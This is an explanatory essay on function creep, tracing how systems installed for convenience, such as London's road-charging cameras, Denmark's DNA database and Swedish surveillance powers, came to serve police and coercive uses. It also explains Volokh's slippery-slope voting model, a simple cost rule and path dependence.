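# How Systems Installed for Convenience Become Infrastructure for Policing and Control

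## What does it mean for a convenience system to become an instrument of control?

Some cities charge drivers to enter the centre and enforce the charge with cameras that read number plates. Software checks each plate against a list of who has paid, so the system has to log which car passed which camera and when. A detective can use the same log to look for a suspect's car, and in London the police obtained it. Cameras installed to check payments can then be used to locate people without being moved.

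A convenience deployment is a system introduced for a low-stakes benefit such as faster payment, simpler distribution or easier entry. The charging camera is one example, as are bus cards, ration databases and door scanners. Unlike a cash box or a paper ticket, these systems can identify a person, record what that person did, and sometimes turn the person away. Coercive use begins when someone uses those abilities to detain, exclude, punish or deter people, or to withhold something they need. "Coercive" is a neutral term here and includes uses that most people support, such as arresting a burglar.

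### Function creep and surveillance creep

This kind of change is usually called function creep, a gradual, contestable shift in what a data system is for, beyond the purpose first given for it. Hundreds of publications a year used the term before anyone analysed it. The Tilburg legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops did so in *The concept of function creep* (2021), defining it as “imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity”.

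A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, which is partly a question of norms. AI Digital Ethics Utrecht's *function creep* (2024), a page of course notes, gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull, though few people would call that its function. A database's function is less obvious. Somebody has to declare its purpose, and the notes raise the question of who that should be.

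"Transformative" means that the system changes in kind, as when cameras installed to bill drivers are used to locate suspects. Going from ten cameras to twenty is only growth. A change can happen "imperceptibly" even when the public knows about each step, because each looks like slightly more of the same and people miss how far the steps have led. In Koops's terms, the change looks linear but is not. This also makes it "contestable". In the announcement of Tilburg University's *TILT seminar* on the paper, Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation on the ground that people have not properly acknowledged the change as a transformation, and so have not had the discussion it calls for. A contestable change may still turn out to be good, although Koops grants that the term "function creep" is pejorative, since "creep" suggests stealth and uncanniness.

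Swedish surveillance law shows how a transformation can pass for a small step, even when it happens through published bills. Markus Naarttijärvi, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, traces the history in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). A 1973 act let the authorities, with a court order, tap the phones of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not safely send back. It usually covered at most three people a year. Official committees considered and rejected wider powers in 1988 and 1989, the first calling further exceptions "out of the question". In 2007 the legislature gave the security service a wider preventive mandate anyway, which the government defended as unexceptional by citing the 1973 act as a precedent. A 2012 act then opened up call and location records wherever they might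 be of particular importance in preventing or detecting fairly serious crime, and let the agencies authorise their own requests. Prosecutors took over that task in 2019, after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

The American sociologist Gary Marx had written about "surveillance creep" much earlier, in *Undercover*, his 1988 book on covert policing. Deflem (1992), in *The Invisibilities of Social Control*, summarises the pattern Marx found: more agencies took up undercover tactics, used them against more types of crime, and widened their goals from gathering information to drawing suspects into offences. Surveillance creep, then, is the spread of a surveillance technique, whoever owns it, while function creep is a change in what a single system is used for. Writers often conflate the two, and in the charging-camera case both happen at once. Marx (2015), in *Surveillance Studies*, also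 describes surveillance "gallop", a faster form of creep, and the opposite process, "constriction", in which the law limits or bans a previously unregulated tactic. His examples of constriction include the American act of 2008 against genetic discrimination.

### Is creep the exception or the rule?

Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute, thinks the word "creep" misleads because it suggests that systems normally keep to their purpose and that repurposing is a lapse. In his view, engineers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and creep is the systems' "modus operandi". A gate that controls who enters company grounds can also track attendance, or check during an epidemic whether workers wear masks. A model that finds tents in satellite images can estimate how many people live in a camp. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense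 Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses a neutral term, "adaptability", for the same property in AI systems, and lists accessible model weights and replaceable components among the things that increase it.

Kornweitz's most interesting case involves no new processing of data. The UN World Food Programme keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE, which local partners help to fill. When the programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis firm with ties to the intelligence services, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would treat them as suppliers of data to American agencies and retaliate. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the danger to the workers came from what the database could have been used for. We can call this installed capability, meaning what a system already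 in place could be used to do with little further spending, whether or not anyone now uses it that way. Marx's "surveillance slack", the gap between potential and practice, is a similar idea.

Kornweitz is right about the design of these systems but less convincing about the term "function creep". He also applies it to a study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm for scoring patients' health risks rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. If auditing a system for bias is function creep too, the term no longer distinguishes anything. Koops's definition still distinguishes some changes from others, since a change can be routine even if nobody has properly discussed it. Kornweitz's objection does still support a narrower point, that an organisation that installs a face scanner should assume someone will propose a second use for it.

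In 2017, the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom described "inverted function creep", in which designers aim for the widest possible use from the start and collect whatever their broad terms of service allow. Koops's definition, which compares present use with proper activity, is hard to apply to such a system because it never had a narrow purpose.

### The parts of a system

Dividing a system into its parts makes it easier to see what has changed and what could change. Every system discussed so far has some version of five parts.

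| Part | What it does | Road-charging camera | Workplace gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Brings people or their property into the system | Vehicle registration, payment account | Employer issues a badge |
| Identifier | Ties an event to one person or thing | Number plate | Badge number or face |
| Sensor | Picks up the identifier at a place and time | Camera and plate-reading software | Reader at the door |
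| Record | Keeps what the sensor picked up | Log of plates, places and times | Log of entries and exits |
| Rule | Allows or refuses | No payment, so a penalty follows | No valid badge, so the door stays shut |

The rule operates at an access gate, which is any physical or digital point where a system determines whether a person may enter, pay, travel or receive something. The charging camera lets every car through and sends the bill later, so it is useful to the police almost entirely for its record. The workplace gate, by contrast, can stop someone on the spot even if it keeps no log. Many systems have both a rich record, which helps people who investigate, and a strict rule, which helps people who want to exclude others.

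Marx's 2015 article instead divides surveillance into seven stages, from choosing the tool and the subjects, through collecting, processing and interpreting data, to using the results and deciding what happens to the data. These stages follow an act of surveillance through time, whereas the five parts are things an inspector could examine. His last stage is still relevant to the record, because a log that the operator wipes every night is of little use to a detective who arrives a month later.

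### Five kinds of change

A system can acquire new users, new purposes or new data, cover new people, or carry new consequences. Denmark's police DNA database went through the first four changes within a few years, and *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) describes them in enough detail to tell them apart. The case shows how the changes relate to one another, but not how a convenience becomes coercive, because the database was a police tool from the start.

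The Danish parliament created the database in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes, chiefly homicide, sexual assault, battery and arson. Burglary had never come up in six years of political debate, and the law did not let the police register burglars. But it did let them store unidentified profiles from any crime scene, and that autumn the police on the island of Bornholm, who had what they called an epidemic of burglaries, used this loophole. Burglars tended to leave cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles behind, and a newer laboratory technique worked on the saliva left on them, while an older one had needed visible amounts of blood or semen. The officers stored these profiles and compared them with a blood sample whenever they charged someone with burglary. Early in 2001 one man matched four stored traces and ended up facing 44 counts of burglary and theft.

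New data made this new purpose possible. Other police districts copied the method, and Copenhagen's officers used it against hash dealers. By 2004 unidentified burglary profiles outnumbered all other kinds in the database combined. In 2005 parliament extended the database to new people by allowing the police to register burglars, dealers and most others facing charges that carried a prison sentence. By 2017 it held profiles of more than 110,000 people, up from about 400 in its first months. Police abroad also gained use of the database. Danish police were already running searches for other European forces in 2004, and a treaty that seven EU states agreed at Prüm in 2005 provided for linking the national databases for automatic searching. Incompatible software and differing DNA profiles delayed the work, and the network was still only partly working five years after its deadline of August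 2011.

A system can begin receiving new data without any change in its official task. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) argues that certain changes to a system's data or algorithm should count as repurposing even when the system still performs the same computation. In Sweden, Naarttijärvi found legislators reusing, almost word for word, an assessment that call records reveal little, while the records grew from numbers dialled on a landline into a minute-by-minute trace of a phone's location.

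A new consequence is the easiest change to overlook. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that function creep, defined as a system doing more than its designers intended, leaves out cases where an institution keeps its purpose but shifts how it works, for instance from supporting claimants towards controlling them. Naarttijärvi calls a similar change "safeguard rollback". Sweden's 2007 act allowed surveillance only if there were particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. An evaluation found that the police could rarely meet this test, and since 2015 the act has required only a "significant risk", with a still looser standard for anyone who belongs to a suspect organisation. The law's aim did not change, but it became easier to put someone under surveillance.

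These kinds of change usually occur together, and the last example arguably involves new people as well. It still helps to separate them, because a remedy for one may not address another. Purpose limitation, the legal rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, directly addresses new purposes. It does much less to restrain a system that keeps its purpose but becomes harsher.

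### Why "low-stakes" describes a use

The stakes of a system depend on how it is used. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, observes that the law mostly regulates the use of a technology rather than the technology itself, and gives the railway as an example. Track that carried passengers and freight could also carry an army, and Prussia paid for lines that made no commercial sense because they had military value. Data systems are more flexible than track. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) points out that organisations use facial recognition to unlock phones, board aircraft passengers, take payment for groceries and judge job applicants. A phone's owner can type a passcode if the system fails, but a job applicant may lose a living. Analytical methods can be reused just as easily. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes a passage from Mark Andrejevic's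 book *Infoglut* in which the tools for finding customers about to change phone company are also used to look for terrorists.

An error can also have more serious consequences when data are put to a new use. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, regards creep as inherent in innovation but warns that data lose quality when they move to a new use. If a road-charging camera misreads a number plate, the wrong person may be billed, but the same misreading in a police search can lead officers to stop the wrong driver.

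None of this makes repurposing illegitimate in itself. The Danish parliament legalised the burglary searches after the fact, by an ordinary vote, and Bøge and Lauritsen insist that creep is not necessarily bad. The public often goes along too, though people may approve of one new use and still fear the next. In a 2013 Pew poll reported in Reason's *How Mission Creep Makes NSA Surveillance Creepier*, 56 percent of Americans found it acceptable for the National Security Agency to obtain secret court orders tracking millions of people's phone records to investigate terrorism. The sociologist James Rule suspected that they would think again if they considered how else the capability might be used. The poll can't test this, because its question specified terrorism. Focus groups on civil drones in *‘You Wouldn’t have Your Granny Using Them’* give his suspicion some support. Participants worried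 that operators would win approval with socially valuable uses and then move on to frivolous ones, and that tight rules would loosen once the drones were flying.

With AI systems, such worries should be raised before installation. Deployment gating means deciding in advance whether an AI system may be used, and on what conditions. The decision can rest only on the intended purpose, as declared by the provider, or it can also consider what the system will be capable of once installed. Marx already takes the wider view in *An Ethics for the New (and Old) Surveillance*, a draft chapter about surveillance tools in general. He asks whether adopting a tool will set a precedent for unwanted uses, and how easily an organisation could give it up after it has spent heavily and people have a stake in keeping it.

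## Why does an installed system make coercive use easier to adopt?

Once a government has paid for a system, it can adopt a harsher use without paying for the system again. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope, in which a first decision makes a second one more likely by making it cheaper. This can happen even if nobody changes their mind about right and wrong or treats the first decision as a precedent. Volokh illustrates the idea with a hypothetical vote on street cameras.

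### The street-camera vote

In Volokh's example, a city considers putting video cameras on lamp posts to deter and solve street crime. In the modest version, the police record over the tapes every day and have no face recognition, so the cameras help with muggings but are not much use for following the government's enemies. In the full version, the police keep the tapes permanently and run face recognition on them. Ignoring cost, 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want only the modest version, and 60 percent want the full version but would settle for the modest one. Volokh then supposes that 30 percent of each group that wants cameras objects to the cost, which is 6 percent of all voters from the modest group and 18 percent from the full group.

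| Voters | Share | Install modest cameras | Install the full version at once | Upgrade modest cameras later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want no cameras | 20% | No | No | No |
| Want only modest cameras, object to the cost | 6% | No | No | No |
| Want only modest cameras, accept the cost | 14% | Yes | No | No |
| Want the full version, object to the cost | 18% | No | No | Yes |
| Want the full version, accept the cost | 42% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
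| Total in favour | | 56% | 42% | 60% |

Volokh assumes that a change in the law needs about 55 percent support, because legislatures have features, such as a second chamber, that make laws harder to pass. A proposal to install cameras with face recognition and keep the tapes therefore fails with 42 percent. Cameras without those features pass with 56 percent, because another 14 percent support them. A few years later, somebody proposes adding face recognition and keeping the tapes. The cameras are already up, so the 18 percent who had objected only to the cost now vote yes, and the city adopts the system it would have rejected at the start, with 60 percent support.

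The moderates who accepted the cost fare worst, because their 14 percent got the cameras installed and they end up with the outcome they like least. If they had foreseen this and voted no, the modest cameras would also have failed, with 42 percent of the vote. Neither vote could have given them their first choice, modest cameras that stayed modest.

The middle position is unstable because of the 18 percent. The options run along a line from no cameras, through modest cameras, to the full version. Most people's preferences on such a line are "single-peaked", meaning they have one favourite and like the other options less the further they are from it. The 18 percent like no cameras best, because cameras are expensive. But if the city is going to spend the money anyway, they want as much surveillance as it will buy, and their least favourite option is paying for cameras and then wiping the tapes.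 Their preferences are "multi-peaked", high at both ends of the line and low in the middle. So they side with the opponents of cameras before installation and with the supporters of face recognition afterwards.

The money already spent also makes full surveillance harder to reverse. Once the full version is running, a proposal to scrap it would win 40 percent of the vote, from the groups of 20, 6 and 14 percent. Before the city spent the money, the 18 percent group would also have preferred no cameras to full surveillance, bringing the total to 58 percent.

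Volokh himself says the example is highly stylised, and its result depends heavily on the numbers. With the other figures held fixed, the slope works only if between about 8 and 31 percent of camera supporters object to the cost. Above that range, the modest cameras fail as well. Below it, the full version passes on the first vote, so the modest step makes no difference. The slope also requires at least 55 percent of voters to want face recognition in principle, which is a serious restriction. The mechanism removes a financial obstacle to something that a sufficient majority already favours, but can't by itself bring in a use that most people think wrong.

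However, many real systems acquire new uses without a vote. The Bornholm police, for instance, did not ask parliament before they began storing burglars' DNA. Volokh writes mainly about legislatures and courts and says he has not looked closely at administrative decisions. A police chief or agency head who can decide alone does not need to reach 55 percent, and the comparison of costs and benefits is a larger part of the decision.

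### A simple cost rule

That comparison can be written as a rule. It is an illustration, with made-up numbers in arbitrary units. An organisation adopts a coercive use when

G > F + r + P

where G is the gain the organisation expects, F is the cost of building the system, r is the cost of adapting it to the new use, and P is the political cost, such as protests, lawsuits and lost votes.

Let G = 40, F = 100, r = 5 and P = 20. Before the system is installed, the coercive use would cost 125 and bring in 40, so a sensible official would not propose it. After installation, F is already paid, so the cost falls to 25 and the use is worth adopting. If opponents can raise P to 40, the cost rises to 45 and the use is no longer worth adopting. The gain is 40 throughout, so the decision can change without anyone becoming more interested in control.

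Installation also makes more uses worth considering. With P at 20, a use had to be worth more than 125 to justify building the system, but only more than 25 to justify using one that already existed. Few cities would build a network of plate-reading cameras to catch burglars, but they might well let detectives search one that drivers' charges had already paid for. A convenience deployment therefore matters even if its designers have no interest in policing, because its own budget covers the system and whoever wants the coercive use never has to justify F.

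Economists advise people to ignore money they cannot recover when they choose what to do next. An official who follows this advice will leave F out of the calculation, so the slope doesn't depend on anybody reasoning badly. But the official will count harm to the people targeted only through P, and so will see little reason to avoid a use that badly hurts people with few votes and no lawyers.

Real prices show how much protection F and similar costs used to give. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", since following someone for weeks took a large team. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and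 Soltani, 2014) estimates that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour. A covert tail on foot needs about five agents, so it costs $250 an hour, or $168,000 for 28 days around the clock. This method leaves out the purchase of equipment and counts only what each further investigation costs. An agency makes the same comparison once it has a system in place.

Bankston and Soltani propose that courts should treat a new tracking technique as a likely violation of privacy when it is ten times cheaper than the one it replaces. They build on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argued that practical obstacles work as unwritten privacy rights, and that lawmakers can replace them with legal obstacles when technology removes them. In the rule's terms, the law would raise P as F and r fall. They admit that a tenfold drop is a rough threshold, but a court could check it.

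### When the first step supplies information

Records can make a later coercive step easier, just as equipment can. Volokh's leading example is gun registration. Without a register, a government that wanted to confiscate guns would have to search every home, which would be expensive, would enrage even people who don't own guns, and would be unconstitutional in the United States. A register lets the police identify which homes to search. A magistrate may also accept the registration as probable cause for a search warrant, so registration makes confiscation legally easier as well as less expensive and less politically difficult.

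Gun confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia. Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped to cause it, but he thinks registration probably made confiscation easier to carry out. He also cites an example from the legal scholar Peter Swire that is closer to a system installed for convenience. The US government introduced Social Security numbers with an assurance that they would not serve as national identity numbers, but once it had paid to set them up, it was tempting to use them for other purposes. In both cases, the valuable parts are the enrolment and the identifier, which are expensive to create but cheap to copy.

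### Attitudes, evasion and experience

An installed system can also change what people find acceptable, which lowers P. People tend to infer from a rule's existence that the reasons for it were sound, but they may forget what those reasons were. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a post from Volokh's serialisation of his article on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. The narrow justification for these cameras is that the government may photograph people while they break traffic laws. Once the original debate has faded, advocates of citywide cameras can cite the same policy as proof that the government may record anything people do in public. Volokh thinks something similar happened to *Smith v. Maryland*, the ruling that let American police collect, without a warrant, the numbers a person dials. The court relied partly on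 callers knowing that the phone company keeps such records, since they see their long-distance calls on the monthly bill. More than twenty years later, people applied the ruling to internet tracking without mentioning that reason, which did not fit the internet.

Rules that people can dodge create a demand for stricter rules. Volokh missed this when he defended red-light cameras in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2001. His preferred scheme let a car's owner escape the fine by showing that somebody else had been driving. Readers pointed out that drivers could wear floppy hats and large sunglasses, and that the government would then come under pressure to fine the owner regardless. Some people who would have called that unfair at the start might prefer it to watching offenders get away. Here too the preferences are multi-peaked, although no money is saved. In another of Volokh's hypothetical votes,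 a strictly enforced ban on marijuana fails with 50 percent if proposed outright. A leniently enforced ban passes with 60 percent, and strict enforcement then passes with 60 percent as well, because a fifth of the voters would rather have no ban but prefer strict enforcement to a ban that people flout. Similarly, employees who lend each other their badges at a workplace gate would give the employer a reason to scan faces.

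Administrators learn by running a system, and what they learn makes the next use look less risky. Volokh illustrates this with school vouchers, where some voters oppose a broad scheme on principle while others like the idea but expect the government to botch it. A small scheme that works reassures the second group and can change the outcome of the vote. Similarly, an agency that has spent five years matching number plates to payments knows how often the software misreads a plate and which contractors are reliable, so it can make a more credible offer to the police than an agency starting from nothing. However, a first scheme that fails badly makes voters more sceptical of a larger one.

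### Dependence and the cost of removal

People who dislike a new use of a system may find it hard to get rid of the system because they have come to depend on it. Social scientists use the term "path dependence" for the general pattern in which early steps in one direction make it increasingly hard to change course.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody has a preference at first, but each side becomes better to drive on as more people use it, and soon everyone drives on the same side. Something as trivial as a dog running into the road may determine which side that is. It is not necessarily the better side, and a small inducement to individual drivers will not get them to switch afterwards.

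In Arthur's formal model, two types of user with opposite tastes choose between two technologies, and each technology's payoff rises with the number of people who have already chosen it. Suppose one type values technology A 10 units more than technology B, and each earlier adoption adds 1 unit to a technology's payoff. Once B is ahead by more than 10 adoptions, even the people who prefer A will choose B, so A gains no more users. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that this tendency toward lock-in can become stronger when people correctly anticipate what others will choose.

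The best-known case is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs soon removed the mechanical reason for the layout. But touch typing, which arrived late in that decade, developed on QWERTY machines. Keyboards had to match typists' training, each new QWERTY typist made the layout more attractive to employers, and retraining was expensive. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so they adapted to the typists, and QWERTY had effectively won by the mid-1890s.

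In David's story, the machines were easy to alter, but what people had learned was expensive to change. Critics dispute whether better technologies really lost in cases like this one, but that hardly matters for a system of control. A bus company that has thrown out its cash boxes, dismissed the people who counted the coins and moved its passengers to registered cards cannot go back just by switching off the card readers.

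Political systems are harder to reverse than products. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that Arthur's four sources of lock-in all apply to laws and institutions. These are high set-up costs, learning, the advantage of doing what others do, and the wish to back the expected winner. He also argues that the usual remedies are weaker in politics. No competitor drives a bad agency out of business. Politicians who make a change face the difficulties now, while their successors get the benefits. Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, refused to spend political capital on a problem due in 2010 because it would be "some other guy's problem." Constitutions and statutes are also deliberately difficult to change. Pierson adds that people who hold authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, a source of lock-in missing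 from Arthur's account. An agency that controls an access gate is in a good position to do this.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that such avoidable mistakes should be rare, because investors can profit by backing whichever option is better in the long run. Pierson concedes that the argument has merit for products but points out that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for it. He also allows for exceptions, such as the British government's shift to metric units. The market could hardly have achieved this, but the government managed it because the main difficulty was getting everybody to change at once and the switch was fairly cheap.

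Path dependence explains why a system stays in place, but not why anyone uses it coercively. A bus card may be impossible to abolish and still be used only to pay fares for fifty years. The danger arises when a second use is easy to add and the people who object to it can no longer credibly threaten to abandon the system.

### Is this just a slippery-slope fallacy?

Many people regard slippery-slope arguments as fallacious, and some of the arguments are. A common objection is that a society can take the first step and refuse the second because the two are plainly different. Wibren van der Burg, whom Volokh quotes, says that someone who trusts democracy sees no need to stop yet, because if we can stop now, we will be able to stop later.

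Volokh replies that "we" does not mean the same people each time. In the street-camera vote, 42 percent support both versions. The 14 percent join them to pass the modest cameras, and the 18 percent join them to pass the upgrade. The moderates can see the difference between the two versions, but they lack the votes to stop the upgrade. The line holds only if enough other people draw it in the same place, and a logical distinction doesn't ensure that they will.

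Critics also object that slippery slope arguments would rule out too much. A police department may lead to an armed police force, and an armed force to a police state, yet hardly anyone concludes that there should be no police. Volokh accepts this example. He defines a slippery slope as a case where a first decision materially raises the chance that others will take a second, and he weighs that chance along with how good the first step is and how bad the second would be. Refusing the first step has risks too, because voters tired of obstruction may support the harsher measure.

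This reply works only for arguments that name a mechanism. The claim that bus cards lead to tyranny needs a reason, such as which officials would want the travel records, what it would cost to hand them over and who could object. With those details, it becomes an ordinary forecast, which may turn out to be wrong. The critics have a stronger case when they ask for evidence. Volokh explains that he relies on hypothetical cases because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or the second would have happened anyway. His model shows that a slide can happen among voters whose principles stay fixed, but not how often it does.

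### When the slope fails

Voters can stop at a middle position if enough of them prefer it. In one version of Volokh's street-camera vote, 30 percent want no cameras, 40 percent want modest cameras and 30 percent want the full version, all with single-peaked preferences. The moderates join the enthusiasts to install the cameras, then join the opponents to refuse the upgrade, with a 70 percent majority each time. The first step can also provoke opposition to further steps. Gun registration, for example, might energise gun owners' groups and make confiscation less likely.

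Volokh names two ways out when the votes are less favourable. One is a constitutional barrier to the second use, which makes P very large in the cost rule. The barrier also makes it safer to vote for the first use. Without one, a city may reject modest cameras that most people think are a good idea, only because enough of them fear what would come next. Volokh calls this loss the "slippery slope inefficiency". The barrier helps only to the extent that people trust the courts to enforce it. A promise in an ordinary statute is weaker. A law permitting red-light cameras could expressly forbid fining the owner for somebody else's driving, and Volokh thinks this would carry some moral or political weight, but a later legislature could repeal it. Purpose limitation has the same weakness wherever it rests on ordinary legislation.

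The other exit is to buy equipment that is incompatible with the second use, such as cameras that cannot work with face-recognition software. This raises r, the adaptation cost. With G at 40 and P at 20, the coercive use is not worth adopting if r is 20 or more. Unlike a promise, this obstacle does not depend on the goodwill of later officials, but somebody can always pay to remove it, as with the incompatibility between camera systems in London. It may also disappear by accident when the cameras wear out, because a city that chooses replacements for price and picture quality may buy ones that work with face recognition before anyone has proposed using it.

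## How did road charging and fare payment come to serve the police?

London has charged drivers to enter its centre since 2003, and Transport for London (TfL) runs the cameras that enforce the charge. According to its privacy notice for drivers, *Road User Charging*, TfL deletes the images within 21 days once it knows a driver owes nothing. The Metropolitan Police can keep their copy of the same reading for a year. They gained their rights to this data in stages between 2007 and 2022.

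### From terrorism to ordinary crime

The police first got TfL's data in 2007, for national security only. The Home Secretary signed a certificate that exempted TfL and the police from parts of data protection law for that purpose. Ministers were already considering wider uses. ITPro's *Police to use congestion cameras to hunt criminals* describes a leaked Home Office plan to send the police bulk number-plate data from 1,500 charging cameras for purposes beyond counter-terrorism.

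For ordinary crime, officers still had to send TfL a separate request each time. Mayor Boris Johnson promised them direct access in his 2012 re-election manifesto. Hoscik (2015) explains in *Met granted access to TfL's CCTV network after Londoners back Mayor's pledge* that the aim was to save the time and money spent on these requests. A continuous feed removed the paperwork, but it also removed a safeguard, because TfL expects the police to show in each request that the data will help with a specific crime or offender.

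Johnson held a public consultation in 2014, even though he had won the election on this promise. MayorWatch's *Londoners to be consulted over Met access to C Charge cameras* quotes a briefing in which officials warned that the proposal "is significant and may be controversial". Eight in ten respondents supported the proposal.

MayorWatch's *Met could store photos of all drivers and passengers entering central London* reprints the survey questions, which may have encouraged support for the change. In a telephone poll of 1,000 Londoners, interviewers asked for an opinion only after saying that the police wanted the data to crack down on crime and track known offenders. The 2014 questionnaire opened by asking about public bodies sharing information to save money. Some participants were still uneasy, and described the change as the first step of a “stealthy creep” towards other uses.

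### The "social development" power

Public support was not enough, because TfL, which Parliament had set up to run transport, had no legal power to give the police a general feed. The Mayor of London got round this by delegating to TfL the power to grant access, as set out in *MD2977 Delegation to TfL to grant ANPRC data access to MPS*, the 2022 decision that replaced Johnson's.

The Greater London Authority Act 1999 lets the Mayor do anything he considers will further "the promotion of social development in Greater London". Johnson reasoned that camera data would help the police prevent and detect crime, and that less crime would promote social development. The Act also lets the Mayor delegate his powers to TfL, and a delegated power then counts as TfL's own. In January 2015 Johnson delegated this power so that TfL could share the data with the police. The police could then receive the plate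 number, date, time and place of every reading from the charging cameras that TfL operated at the time.

TfL has since cited its limited powers as a protection against function creep. Its *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2022) for the expansion of a charge on polluting vehicles uses this argument to reject requests from the public to use the cameras to catch uninsured drivers. The argument has some merit, since TfL could not have opened the feed without an elected politician's signature, but that one signature was enough and Parliament did not have to vote. German law, by contrast, allows truck-toll data to be used only for the toll.

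### Images, and cameras that did not yet exist

Johnson's feed contained text but no pictures. A police assessment written before the feed started said the force might consider access to images later. When London Assembly member Jenny Jones asked about this in 2015, Johnson replied that the consultation had suggested images might follow and that only technical limitations prevented it. MayorWatch found that the consultation questions had mentioned "data" but never images.

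By 2022 newer cameras had removed the technical limitation. That May, Johnson's successor Sadiq Khan signed a two-stage delegation. The first stage allowed the police to receive still images, showing a vehicle's make, model and colour, from the cameras whose text they could already receive. The second created a way for the police to access later networks, including about 800 cameras that TfL had installed for the Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ), where drivers of older, more polluting vehicles pay a daily charge. TfL had extended this zone from the centre to inner London in October 2021.

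Khan's delegation also applied in advance to a London-wide ULEZ that he had only proposed, and to a future "smart" charging scheme that TfL had barely begun to explore. In each case the police would first have to assess the effects on privacy and equality and satisfy TfL that access was necessary and proportionate, but they would not need a new legal power. In terms of the cost rule, the city had already done part of the work included in r, the cost of adapting a system to a second use, before it had the system.

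Giving the police access cost little. TfL told the Mayor that it had so far incurred no costs solely for this purpose, though it expected some for transferring images. The police could also save money by retiring some of their own ageing cameras and relying on TfL's new ones. That would make it harder to end their access later, because they would have to replace the cameras they had retired.

The images let the police see more, but they also help catch errors. TfL puts its cameras' accuracy at 95 percent, so about one reading in twenty may be wrong. Before TfL fines anyone, two people check the plate against the photograph. The police had no photographs from TfL, and they acknowledge that misreadings can lead officers to contact or even arrest innocent people. If a camera misreads a blue van's plate as that of a red hatchback on the computer's list, a picture makes it much easier to rule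 out the hatchback. But the newer cameras also have a wider view, and ITPro's *Legal challenge for Sadiq Khan over ANPR expansion, Met access to data* notes that TfL had raised the risk of capturing images unintentionally. The police say their system shrinks every picture until it is extremely unlikely to identify a driver or passenger.

### The three-year gap

While the Mayor was widening the police's rights of access, the police had lost nearly all their access in practice. TfL upgraded its cameras at more than 700 sites in 2021. That October, the Metropolitan Police's *DPIA relating to re-integration of the MPS ANPR system* (2021) recorded that the force would have to reconfigure its connection, which it did not manage to do in time. (A DPIA, or data protection impact assessment, sets out a project's privacy risks, and ANPR is automatic number-plate recognition.) The Metropolitan Police's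 *DPIA relating to the re-integration of TfL data feeds* (2025) says the force lost direct access to nearly all TfL cameras for three years, and attributes the loss to “technical challenges and governance issues”.

The same assessment shows that the police had come to depend heavily on a system they did not own. Before the upgrade, they received 8–10 million readings for the London area, of which 6–8 million came from TfL, or 75–80 percent of their local capability. The assessment does not give a period for these counts, but they are probably daily, because it refers elsewhere to “millions of innocent reads captured each day”.

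Volokh suggested buying equipment that is incompatible with a second use, and London did so by accident. The incompatibility lasted longer than many promises do, but it was not absolute. The police regained access to some cameras for the Queen's funeral in 2022 and again for the King's coronation in 2023, so engineers could make a connection when the authorities wanted one badly enough. The rest of the delay may have had more to do with governance than with technology. The upgrade that cut the text feed also supplied the images, so the police might end up with a richer feed than the one they had lost.

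In January 2025 the police concluded that reconnecting was necessary and proportionate. They asked only for the congestion-charge cameras and the older sites, mostly near the city's edge, that enforce a separate Low Emission Zone for heavier vehicles. They regained at least part of that access within about a year. Turrell (2026), in *Use ULEZ cameras to tackle car theft, City Hall Conservatives say*, reports that the Deputy Mayor for Policing wrote in a letter that the police had access to the congestion-charge cameras but received no data from the ULEZ cameras.

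The second stage of Khan's delegation has therefore gone largely unused, although TfL has expanded the ULEZ to every London borough. TfL's tender notice *Road User Charging (RUC)* puts the whole charging network at about 4,400 cameras, most of which TfL installed for the ULEZ. Police can still ask for data from these cameras case by case. Khan added in *Question No: 2024/3773*, a written exchange with Turrell in November 2024, that TfL and the police were considering a live feed from a limited number of them.

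Opposition is probably one reason for the delay. *Legal challenge over Met surveillance* (Berry, 2022) announced a challenge to Khan's decision. Siân Berry, a Green member of the London Assembly, had warned him privately about a London-wide camera network as early as 2019. According to the London Assembly's *Mayor expresses doubt about Met access camera data*, Khan later told her that access to cameras in the expanded zone would require another assessment and his own decision. He had delegated that step to TfL and the police, so the critics had made access politically harder to grant.

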